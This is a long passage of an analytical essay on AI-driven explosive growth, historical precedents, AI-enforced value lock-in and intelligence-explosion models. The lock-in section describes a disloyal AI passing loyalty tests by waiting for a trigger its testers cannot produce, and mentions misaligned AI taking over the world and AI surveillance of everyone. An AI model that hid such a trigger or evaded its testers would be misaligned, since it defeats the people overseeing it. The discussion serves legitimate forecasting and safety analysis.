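Output can't become infinite. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman takes the infinity in his own curve as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. When he added natural resources that production used up, his simulated economy shot upwards and then crashed.

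Roodman also checked the model against each period using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a sharper break than steady acceleration would produce, which favours something like Hanson's growth modes. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low relative to the model's predictions. Roodman points out that growth has slowed before and then picked up again, but a model that predicts an explosion within decades should fit the decades just before it.

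In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) concedes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900. He argues that even someone who trusts no particular model should give some probability to another speed-up, because growth has sped up so much in the past. That seems right, though the historical growth data can't establish much more.

### Guesses about the distant past

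Much of the early data is guesswork. Both models use population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Guinnane (2021) examined in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. The atlas gives the population of Burma back to 400 BC, although its only evidence is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards. For 35% of countries, it assumes exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected.

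This is a serious problem for anyone who fits curves to the numbers. Hanson found that output grew at a steady rate through the farming era, but McEvedy and Jones had assumed steady population growth for most of that era, so his finding may partly reflect their assumption.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel looked for better evidence, including archaeological data that economists had not used before, and found little support for a long accelerating trend. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump fits the evidence at least as well as gradual acceleration. Christiano replied in the comments that bad data should make people more uncertain but should not favour jumps. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 could erase the apparent acceleration before 1500, and that the real errors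 may well be larger. But he argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records improve, and that a model with several separate growth modes should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable parameters.

### How electricity changed factories

Gradualists such as Narayanan and Kapoor draw on better records. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reprints the economist Paul David's finding that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900, two decades after the bulb was invented. Factories were as slow to electrify. Electric motors provided under 5% of factory power in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929, calculated from the horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

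The delay had several causes. An older factory had one large steam engine or waterwheel, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners at first used a big electric motor to turn the same shafts, and later gave each group of machines its own motor. The large gains came only when every machine had one. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that factories then no longer needed heavy walls to hold up the shafts, so firms could build them on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But it made no sense to knock down a factory that still worked. Electricity from central power stations also remained fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917.

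Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright attribute only part of this acceleration to electricity, because the end of mass immigration had pushed up wages and given employers another reason to reorganise. Still, Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, used records of individual North Carolina factories and found that those that adopted electricity raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

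The gradualists are right that a technology can exist for forty years before it transforms production. But most of the effect came within about a decade, so slow adoption can still end in a fairly sudden change. It is also unclear how much of the delay would apply to superintelligence. Part of the delay arose because people had to work out how to design factories around small motors, and managers had to learn from one another's experience. A superintelligence could presumably do this planning itself, though it would still have to wait for construction.

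### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, studied who gained from British industrialisation. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth. Wages then caught up, with real wages rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

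Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and therefore profitable. Most saving came out of profits, so capitalists took decades to build up enough capital to meet the demand. Once they had, wages grew along with output.

Better data have since made the pause look smaller. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages by about 12%. The gap widened after 1820 but had narrowed again by 1850. His larger disagreement with Allen is over labour's share of income. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, which is the right way to measure what workers could buy. But calculating their share of national income requires adjusting for the prices of everything the country produced, and some of those prices, such as that of exported cotton cloth, were falling fast. On this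 measure, labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits also rose as a share of income, at the expense of landowners.

| | Labour's share, 1800 | Labour's share, 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 55.8% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 60.2% |

Crafts also thinks that rapid population growth held wages down. In the pre-industrial economy, the same growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so a small rise was a fairly good result. He concludes that economists must look elsewhere for a precedent for machines taking income from workers.

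I find his case on labour's share persuasive, but even on his figures two generations of workers saw only small gains.

The pause was also temporary because factories still needed workers, whose labour became more valuable as capital accumulated. That would not help workers if machines could do their jobs too.

### How long the effects last

A transition could also shape the long-run future by creating gaps between places that never close. Economists have looked for such gaps by comparing places' distant past with their present. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn estimated how many people slave traders took from each of 52 present-day African countries between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people relative to their size were the poorest in 2000. On his estimates, a country with an average income would be about 50% richer if its slave exports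 had been one standard deviation lower.

Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong (2010) went back further in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*. They recorded which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 1 and 1500 in the territories of more than a hundred modern countries. Places that were ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next. They estimate that differences in technology in 1500 account for 78% of today's income gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Their results are much stronger for 1500 than for 1000 BC.

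Morgan Kelly (2019) thinks many such findings may be statistical accidents. Neighbouring countries resemble each other in ways such as climate, religion and trade, so 52 countries don't provide 52 independent pieces of evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly took more than two dozen of these studies and replaced the historical variable with random numbers that were similar for nearby places. In most of the studies, the random numbers often explained the present better than the real history did.

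The historical data have problems too. Guinnane quotes the historian Gareth Austin, who says Nunn has no basis for calling guesses about African populations in 1400 "data". Plenty of other evidence shows that the slave trade did terrible harm, but these problems make the size and duration of its economic effect uncertain. And even a gap between continents that lasts 500 years is much briefer than an effect that lasts for much of civilisation's future.

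Rulers have also tried to fix the future deliberately by wiping out rival beliefs. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched the Albigensian Crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that the Church considered heretical. After twenty years of war, inquisitors hunted the survivors. They burned the last known Cathar leader in the region in 1321, and the sect died out. But the Church did not secure the region's loyalty for good, since many people there became Protestant in the sixteenth century.

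In 213 BC Li Si, the minister who had urged the ruler of Qin to seize his moment, persuaded him to order the burning of Confucian books. But the dynasty fell within seven years, and its successor, the Han, made Confucianism the official doctrine. Yet the Qin standardised Chinese writing and created a model of unified empire that later dynasties followed for two thousand years. Japan's rulers banned Christianity in 1614 and enforced the ban with torture and executions, but hidden Christians came forward in Nagasaki in 1865.

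In these cases persecution sometimes destroyed a creed permanently, but it did not keep the persecutors' own creed in place. Destroying one sect among many narrows the range of possible futures only a little. The record may understate how often purges succeed, because a movement that its enemies destroyed completely might leave no trace. All the rulers in the record also depended on human officials and soldiers, and eventually died.

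### Why people read the record differently

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about AI's effects depend heavily on views about history. They divide people in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it will. The two camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

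The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about which curve progress follows. Kurzweil argues that progress is accelerating. Modis supplied much of the data Kurzweil used, but thinks it shows the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but expects each to give way to a steeper one. Early in an S-curve, growth looks almost the same as it would if it were going to keep accelerating, so it's hard to tell from the data who is right. Both approaches have produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

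Fisher and Severini are right that nobody can predict the future by extending a curve, but they go too far in saying that scientific evidence can't settle any of the three questions. People can test whether machines can do difficult intellectual work, and AI's recent results in mathematics have gone a long way towards answering that question. Whether progress will speed up depends partly on how much research AI can do, which people can also measure.

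Two past economic transitions show that growth can speed up enormously, so anyone who rules out a third needs a reason. But two cases are far too few to predict when a third will come or how large it will be. They also suggest that a transition can be irreversible without settling much about values. Eight billion people could not go back to hunting and gathering, but farming societies disagreed about religion, government and slavery for thousands of years.

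None of these cases involved workers who could be copied at will. The nearest precedent is farming families having many children, and farming populations took about 900 years to double. In every new industry, people had to grow up and learn the necessary skills, whereas a company with enough computers could copy a trained AI system in minutes. The slow spread of electricity is therefore a better guide to how much buildings, power supplies and laws could delay AI's effects than to how much a shortage of skilled people could.

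## Whether advanced AI could fix values and institutions for the long run

AI might free rulers from depending on human officials and soldiers, and even from the limits of their own lifespans. If AI systems did all the work of a government and had exactly its founders' goals, they could keep pursuing those goals for as long as the computers ran.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022; published by Forethought in 2023) is the most detailed argument that advanced AI could fix values and institutions for the long run. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They assume only human-level AI, meaning that people can build a system that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. If they are right, it could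 become possible to lock in values and institutions some time before superintelligence arrives, though they allow that stable systems might take longer to develop than AGI itself.

The argument largely leaves open whether anyone would build such an institution. It is compatible with hardly anyone wanting one that they couldn't change later, and with most people reaching similar moral views after enough thought, so that the outcome would be much the same whoever was in charge.

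### Preserving a goal

Until now the best way to pass on a goal has been to write it down, and writing leaves a lot out. Nobody can work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a new technology, because they recorded too little of what they believed. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a copy of a human brain, or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing the goal, including awkward cases, with the people who set it.

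Digital storage can protect such a mind from errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being corrupted between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000 with three copies, about once in 100,000 with five, and about once in 80 million with nine. Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and engineers have more efficient ways to correct errors.

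The calculations assume that errors affect each copy independently, but a meteor could destroy every copy in a building at once. An institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any that were lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. This part of the argument relies mostly on ordinary engineering and is hard to dispute. However, error correction would also preserve the founders' mistakes.

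### Carrying it out

Nobody can yet reliably set the goals of an advanced AI system. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, but think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and people can check these more easily than superhuman ones. An institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods, such as examining every part of a system's workings, because it could stop anyone else from using AI that was quicker to build and less safe. The goals also wouldn't have to match the founder's values exactly, since a founder might prefer a machine that mostly shared their values to a long line of heirs who each changed something.

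Those are good reasons, but the second applies only to an institution already in control. If companies deploy AGI widely before anyone can set its goals, the authors think misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world. That could also settle the long-run future, but with values nobody had chosen.

A system that starts with the right goal might also lose it as it learns, and an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because it catches corrupted data but not a change of mind that comes from processing data correctly. People's values are closely connected to their habits and intuitions, so new experiences can change those values, and the same may be true of AGI.

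The proposed remedy is to compare systems with the stored original and limit how far any of them can drift from it. The institution would often reset systems to a thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it would load several fresh copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed. Systems that had learned less would supervise those that had learned a great deal.

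The institution would also test systems in simulated crises. A disloyal system could pass every test by waiting for a signal that it could recognise but the testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. To catch it, the institution would have to understand the system's internal computations, or watch it closely whenever something unprecedented happened.

Some arguments might change the values of every system that considered them. A very cautious institution could ban those arguments, end philosophy, or halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They are less sure of this step than of the other two because, although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they can't identify and exclude every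 possible source of drift.

### Preventing disruption

For its last step, "AGI and Lock-in" assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself. The paper calls this a dominant institution and argues that little on Earth could then overthrow it.

Natural disasters are a small threat. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger people mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but a civilisation of machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. Such a civilisation would have to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

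Rebels would need people or machines that the institution didn't control. The most extreme way to prevent rebellion, short of killing everyone, would be to have a separate loyal AI watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips that probably had at least the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people this way would have cost about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about a fifth of 2022 output after two decades. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that this much surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space that it didn't govern. They are most uncertain about hacking,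 which might do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

They consider it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. More cautiously, they say there is at least a 20% probability that this is feasible. All these estimates are about what a dominant institution could do if one existed. It is harder to estimate whether one will exist.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

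In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes a more concrete case in which one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever. The dominant power trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution. It then either lets that AGI govern or designs every police and military robot to obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building disloyal robots, and refer disputes to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and, as the working systems learn and change, reloads the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

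Suppose this constitution gives every person one vote, and 500 years later somebody makes a thousand copies of their own mind. The working AGI, which has spent those five centuries among digital minds, rules that each copy may vote. The institution loads ten fresh copies of the original AGI, explains the case, and asks for their ruling. If they agree, the decision stands. If all ten object, the working AGI may have drifted, or it may have learned something about digital minds that would have convinced the founders.

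Finnveden and colleagues say that whether a change counts as drift or learning depends on the founders' goal. If the founders wanted their considered views to prevail, the institution should sometimes side with the better-informed system. If they wanted their original opinions enforced, it should reset that system. The founders therefore have much more control than Madison had over how far their successors may depart from their views.

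The scheme could work without a world ruler. A single country could carry it out at home, and the result would last if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves by treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military AI would obey the treaty.

### Other ways for values to persist

MacAskill describes several other mechanisms, some of which would work without an AGI government. The simplest is immortality. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. Medicine that ended ageing could also keep a biological ruler in power, but it might not do so for much longer. Anders Sandberg, a researcher cited by Finnveden and colleagues, estimates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years, evidently because most lose power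 for other reasons. Copying is more worrying because it would also solve the problem of disloyal subordinates, provided the copies stayed loyal to the original.

People could also design their successors. Each generation so far has grown up with values somewhat different from its parents', but most future minds will probably be AI systems, whose makers may be able to choose their values. A dictator could create a population that sincerely loved the regime and needed no secret police. A democracy could, with good intentions, ensure that new minds shared the moral opinions of the day. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it would end if new minds were designed to agree with existing ones.

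Adults might modify themselves as well. A believer could remove their own capacity to doubt, or a party member could make their loyalty permanent to prove it was real. Some preferences would be hard to change later because they include a wish to keep them, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and to go on wanting it. These choices matter most if the people making them are powerful and live for a very long time.

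Other mechanisms would remove some of the things that have changed values and institutions in the past. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, having discovered nearly everything there is to discover, new inventions will no longer cause such changes. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid many of their own mistakes.

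Concentrated power would remove competition between states. A world dictator could still give up power or have a change of heart, but would never have to listen to an opposing argument. MacAskill also thinks people who seize that much power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, which makes the expected outcome worse than if an average person took over.

If defence is much easier than attack, rival powers could each keep what they have forever. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where each group might be able to defend its own star systems against any attacker. The initial division of star systems would then strongly influence every later division, even if groups traded some of them. If star systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups most powerful at the time would get nearly all of them, while an auction would favour the richest.

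That division could come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that in minutes or hours the Sun gives off enough energy to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one could fix the distribution of power without anybody intending to. Even a fair-minded committee would be making a permanent decision when it allocated star systems.

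Permanent ownership of the stars depends on defence keeping its advantage over attack. On Earth that advantage has never lasted. Castles, for example, eventually stopped protecting their owners. In a 2022 blog post in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson describes a war between two civilisations that meet in deep space. One of them taxes its interior more heavily and masses its forces at the border. If defenders have only a small natural advantage, that civilisation might advance at about 2% of the speed of light and eventually take everything. Hanson presents this as a nightmare scenario that requires several conditions, and he is writing about aliens. But he adds that the parts of a single civilisation would be just as wary of one another if they couldn't cooperate. Nobody knows whether attack or defence will be easier with technology that doesn't exist yet, so permanent ownership is only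 a possibility.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime might not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. If it can keep doubling the period, it never has to give up power, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden and colleagues describe the same process and point out that it lets the regime spread out the investment and decide later exactly what to preserve.

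Whether the process leads to permanent control depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the regime has a 95% chance of surviving each stage, its chance of surviving twenty stages, or about ten million years, is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That chance keeps falling towards zero as more stages pass. But if the 5% risk of failure halves at every stage, the chance of surviving all the stages, however many there are, is about 90%. A regime therefore has to become safer as well as plan further ahead. Past regimes, such as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, rarely managed this for long.

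MacAskill suggests that the framers of the American constitution may already have fixed their values for the long run. Those liberal values have lasted for more than two centuries in modified form, and could last far longer if the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AGI-enforced institutions on them. If so, the decisive choice might come well before the technology that makes it permanent. The example is less helpful to anyone who wants to make such a choice today, because many people have written constitutions and nobody in 1787 could have known which would still be in force when AGI arrived.

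### Competition and decay

Hanson raised the best-known doubts about lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software also decays in practice, even though it never dies of old age.

Hanson develops this point in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. As programmers add features to a large software system and adapt it to new hardware, parts that were once separate come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work than the last, until somebody replaces the system. Laws become tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. A world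 government might decay too, and it would have no healthier rival to replace it.

The evidence about software weakens the lock-in argument less than it seems to. Programs decay because people keep changing them to suit a changing world. An institution that kept a perfect copy of its original systems could go back to them, and one that stopped the world from changing would have less need to adapt. But these measures help only if the institution has no competitors, because an outside power that kept innovating would eventually overtake one that had halted progress to protect its values. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against lock-in in a divided world but much weaker against lock-in by a dominant institution.

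Hanson had already raised the problem of competition in response to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that this may be the most important century in human history, partly because advanced AI could lead to very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. Hanson criticised this on Overcoming Bias, and the two had a short exchange in the comments.

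In *Weak point in "most important century"* (November 2021), Karnofsky called his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and listed the forces that have kept societies changing. He thinks technology could remove most of them, including death, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and governments' inability to see what is going on. In the extreme case, digital people would live in a virtual world that reset itself whenever some key feature changed. He agrees with Hanson that military competition is an exception, because governments with better technology could still attack one another.

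Competition might still end. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months in AI could become the equivalent of several centuries of scientific progress, enough for one power to take over. The great powers might also agree to divide the galaxy between them, or settlements in space might be easy to defend. He gives little reason to think that any of these is likely.

His other reply is that competition could make the future predictable. He says Hanson expects the population to grow until nearly everyone has to work almost all the time just to survive. If the hardest-working and most aggressive minds win every contest, they will end up filling the galaxy, which would greatly narrow the range of possible futures. But this outcome would be path-dependent in MacAskill's sense only if events could easily have gone another way. If competition leads to the same result whatever anyone does, nobody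 alive today can do much about it.

Karnofsky answers that the competitive future is one of three possibilities. In another, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the third, the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately protect variety. He argues that if all three are possible now and this century determines which we get, the century matters enormously even if the future stays open. This argument works only if an open future remains open. But Karnofsky also says that a society opposed to lock-in has repeated chances to change its mind, while a few years under a government that favours lock-in could make it permanent. By that reasoning, an open future will eventually end in lock-in unless somebody locks in the protections that keep it open.

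MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky suggests that the techniques for lock-in could also guarantee basic rights or prevent any dictator from taking power. Hanson thinks the remedy may be more dangerous than the problem, because a central power strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values would also be strong enough to end the reflection and impose its own values.

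### Whether people would choose lock-in

*What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022) compares present society to molten glass, because people can still shape it but it may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that societies start malleable and later become rigid. The feasibility argument supports only the third claim, and only by showing that people could make a society rigid if they set out to do so.

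Those in power may decide against fixing values and institutions for the long run. Elected governments mostly try to improve their citizens' lives and expect their successors to do the same. People who know that their moral views may be wrong also have good reason to leave room for correction.

There are also strong motives for making values and institutions permanent. Dictators have often wanted to control what happened after their deaths. Democrats might want to make sure that no fascist regime could ever take over, and nearly everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that leaders would need unusual stability just to live out their natural lifespans. Once they had paid for surveillance and enforcement to get through those decades, they might keep both going at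 little extra cost. Longer lives would make this more tempting. In a very rich world, stability might cost only a small share of people's wealth.

These motives make some kind of permanent institution fairly likely if the technology works, but they don't make it likely that anyone will fix a detailed set of values. More modest kinds of lock-in are more plausible because they settle less. For example, a ban on one weapon leaves nearly everything else undecided, and a constitution that voters can amend leaves open whatever they might vote for.

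Finnveden and colleagues also argue that lock-in becomes likely given enough time. If a civilisation has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, the chance that it has done so is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000. These figures assume that the state is permanent. If a locked-in society also had a 0.1% chance each year of breaking out, civilisation would be locked in only about half the time over the long run. The argument also gives no reason to expect lock-in this century. MacAskill's case for expecting it that soon relies on AGI arriving soon, rapid technological progress afterwards, and one country or alliance gaining a decisive lead. If any of these fails to happen, lock-in could still occur, but there would be much less reason to expect it soon.

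### How much this century might settle

MacAskill's mechanisms are his answer to people who expect the effects of almost everything except extinction to fade over time. He also argues that extinction is less special than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of space. If both chances are one half, the region has a 25% chance of staying empty. Assuming that those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is then about 75% less valuable than it would be if the alternative were an empty universe. Thinking that ours would be better requires a very long-range prediction, as does thinking that it would be better than what would follow an AI takeover.

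MacAskill estimates, based on his own judgement rather than a model, that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity.

A simple case shows how large this change is. Suppose the future will be either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0. If the chance of a good future is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%. Now suppose an event this century will either raise that chance to 79% or lower it to 21%, with equal probability. In both cases the variance falls by about a third, to 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.166. The event matters a great deal, but whichever way it goes, the less likely future still has a 21% chance.

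Other events would give the same reduction.

| What happens this century | Chance of a good future afterwards | Average variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 50% | 0.25 |
| An event shifts the odds | 79% or 21%, equally likely | 0.166 |
| A one-in-three chance that everything is settled | 100% or 0% if settled, otherwise 50% | 0.167 |

In the last row, there is a two-in-three chance that nothing is settled. MacAskill's figure is therefore consistent both with a century that is certain to shift the long-run future somewhat and with one that will probably settle nothing but might settle everything. The second possibility fits the arguments about permanent AGI institutions better, since such institutions would settle a lot if built and little otherwise.

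The estimate doesn't strictly contradict MacAskill's 2020 paper, which doubted that people today are among the most influential who will ever live. A century could settle a third of the future while giving most donors little chance to steer it. Later people might also have more to decide. If this century accounts for a third of the total variance, at most two other particular centuries could be expected to account for as much, but the remaining two-thirds might disappear in a single event at a date nobody can now predict. The people alive then could be wiser and more influential than we are.

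The two views are still hard to hold with equal confidence. On the base-rate argument in the earlier paper, any one time is very unlikely to be special, and a century that settles a third of a future lasting millions of years would be very special. MacAskill now gives much more weight to what particular technologies could do, so his estimate depends on the strength of the case that AGI will arrive this century and that somebody will gain enough power to make its effects permanent.

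## Economic models of how fast the change would come

MacAskill's estimate for this century assumes that technology would advance very quickly once AGI existed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. Many economists expect the effects to come much more slowly. Both groups use mathematical models, and much of their disagreement is about whether the things AI can't speed up would hold back everything else.

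### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how disruptive such a pace would be by imagining that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and an atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think at their usual speed, so it would be as if technology had advanced normally while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

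They base this expectation on growth in the amount of research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. If human effort grows at 4% a year, AI cognitive work grows by about 2,000% a year, or roughly twentyfold.

Growth like this is easy to overlook while AI does little of the work. If AI now does a thousandth as much research as people do, and its effort grows twentyfold each year, it will do 2% as much after one year, 40% after two, and eight times as much after three. Total research effort rises by less than half in the first two years and more than sixfold in the third. The important moment is therefore when AI's research effort matches that of humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's effort will probably keep growing fast up to that point and beyond it.

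MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on several trends. Developers have increased the computing power used to train leading models by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Anthropic informally estimates that techniques applied after the main training run may add another factor of three. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the combined growth in effective computing power at more than thirtyfold a year. But a thirtyfold increase in this input doesn't make a system thirty times as good at research. The argument also depends on when AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job, which the trends don't show.

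More research also doesn't bring proportionately more progress. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and ideas may get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. The Stanford economist Charles Jones included both effects in a model he published in 1995:

new ideas per year = k × Lᵃ × T¹⁻ᵇ

Here L is the amount of research labour, T is the level of technology and k is a constant. The number a measures how much effort is lost to duplication. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if a is 0.5, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

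This formula gives a rough estimate of how much research it would take to fit a century into a decade. The answer depends on the total research effort, adjusted for duplication, and not on b, because the same ideas are equally hard to find whether people reach them quickly or slowly. If effort grows at 4% a year for a century and a is 1, the total is about 1,240 times this year's effort. To reach the same total in a decade, effort would have to slightly more than double every year. If a is 0.5, effort would have to nearly triple every year.

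Both rates are far below twentyfold, so MacAskill and Moorhouse could be badly wrong about the growth of AI research and their formula would still give a century of progress in a decade. A more serious problem is that labour is the formula's only input. They accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. More researchers cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

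### When AI improves AI

AI research has an extra source of growth, because better AI can do more AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how economists have added this to Jones's model. Let T now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the work, research labour equals computing power, C, multiplied by T. Putting this into the formula gives:

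improvement per year = k × Cᵃ × T¹⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ

If computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates when the exponent on T is greater than 1. This happens when a is greater than b, meaning the extra research that better software makes possible outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. If b is 0.8, each doubling lowers it by about 13%.

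Under the formula, AI could take over all AI research and still improve more and more slowly. So Good was too confident when he said that this kind of feedback would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Multiplying the effects along each feedback loop gives that loop's strength, and progress accelerates by itself only if the strengths add up to more than 1. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by 1.6%. That loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8. If existing algorithms also help directly with finding new ones, with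 a strength of 0.1, the total is 0.9, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

They also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are, to estimate roughly how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. That would require each one-point gain on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came out. But they think this figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon. A better estimate would need data that AI companies have not published, such as how they divide their research spending between staff, data and computing power.

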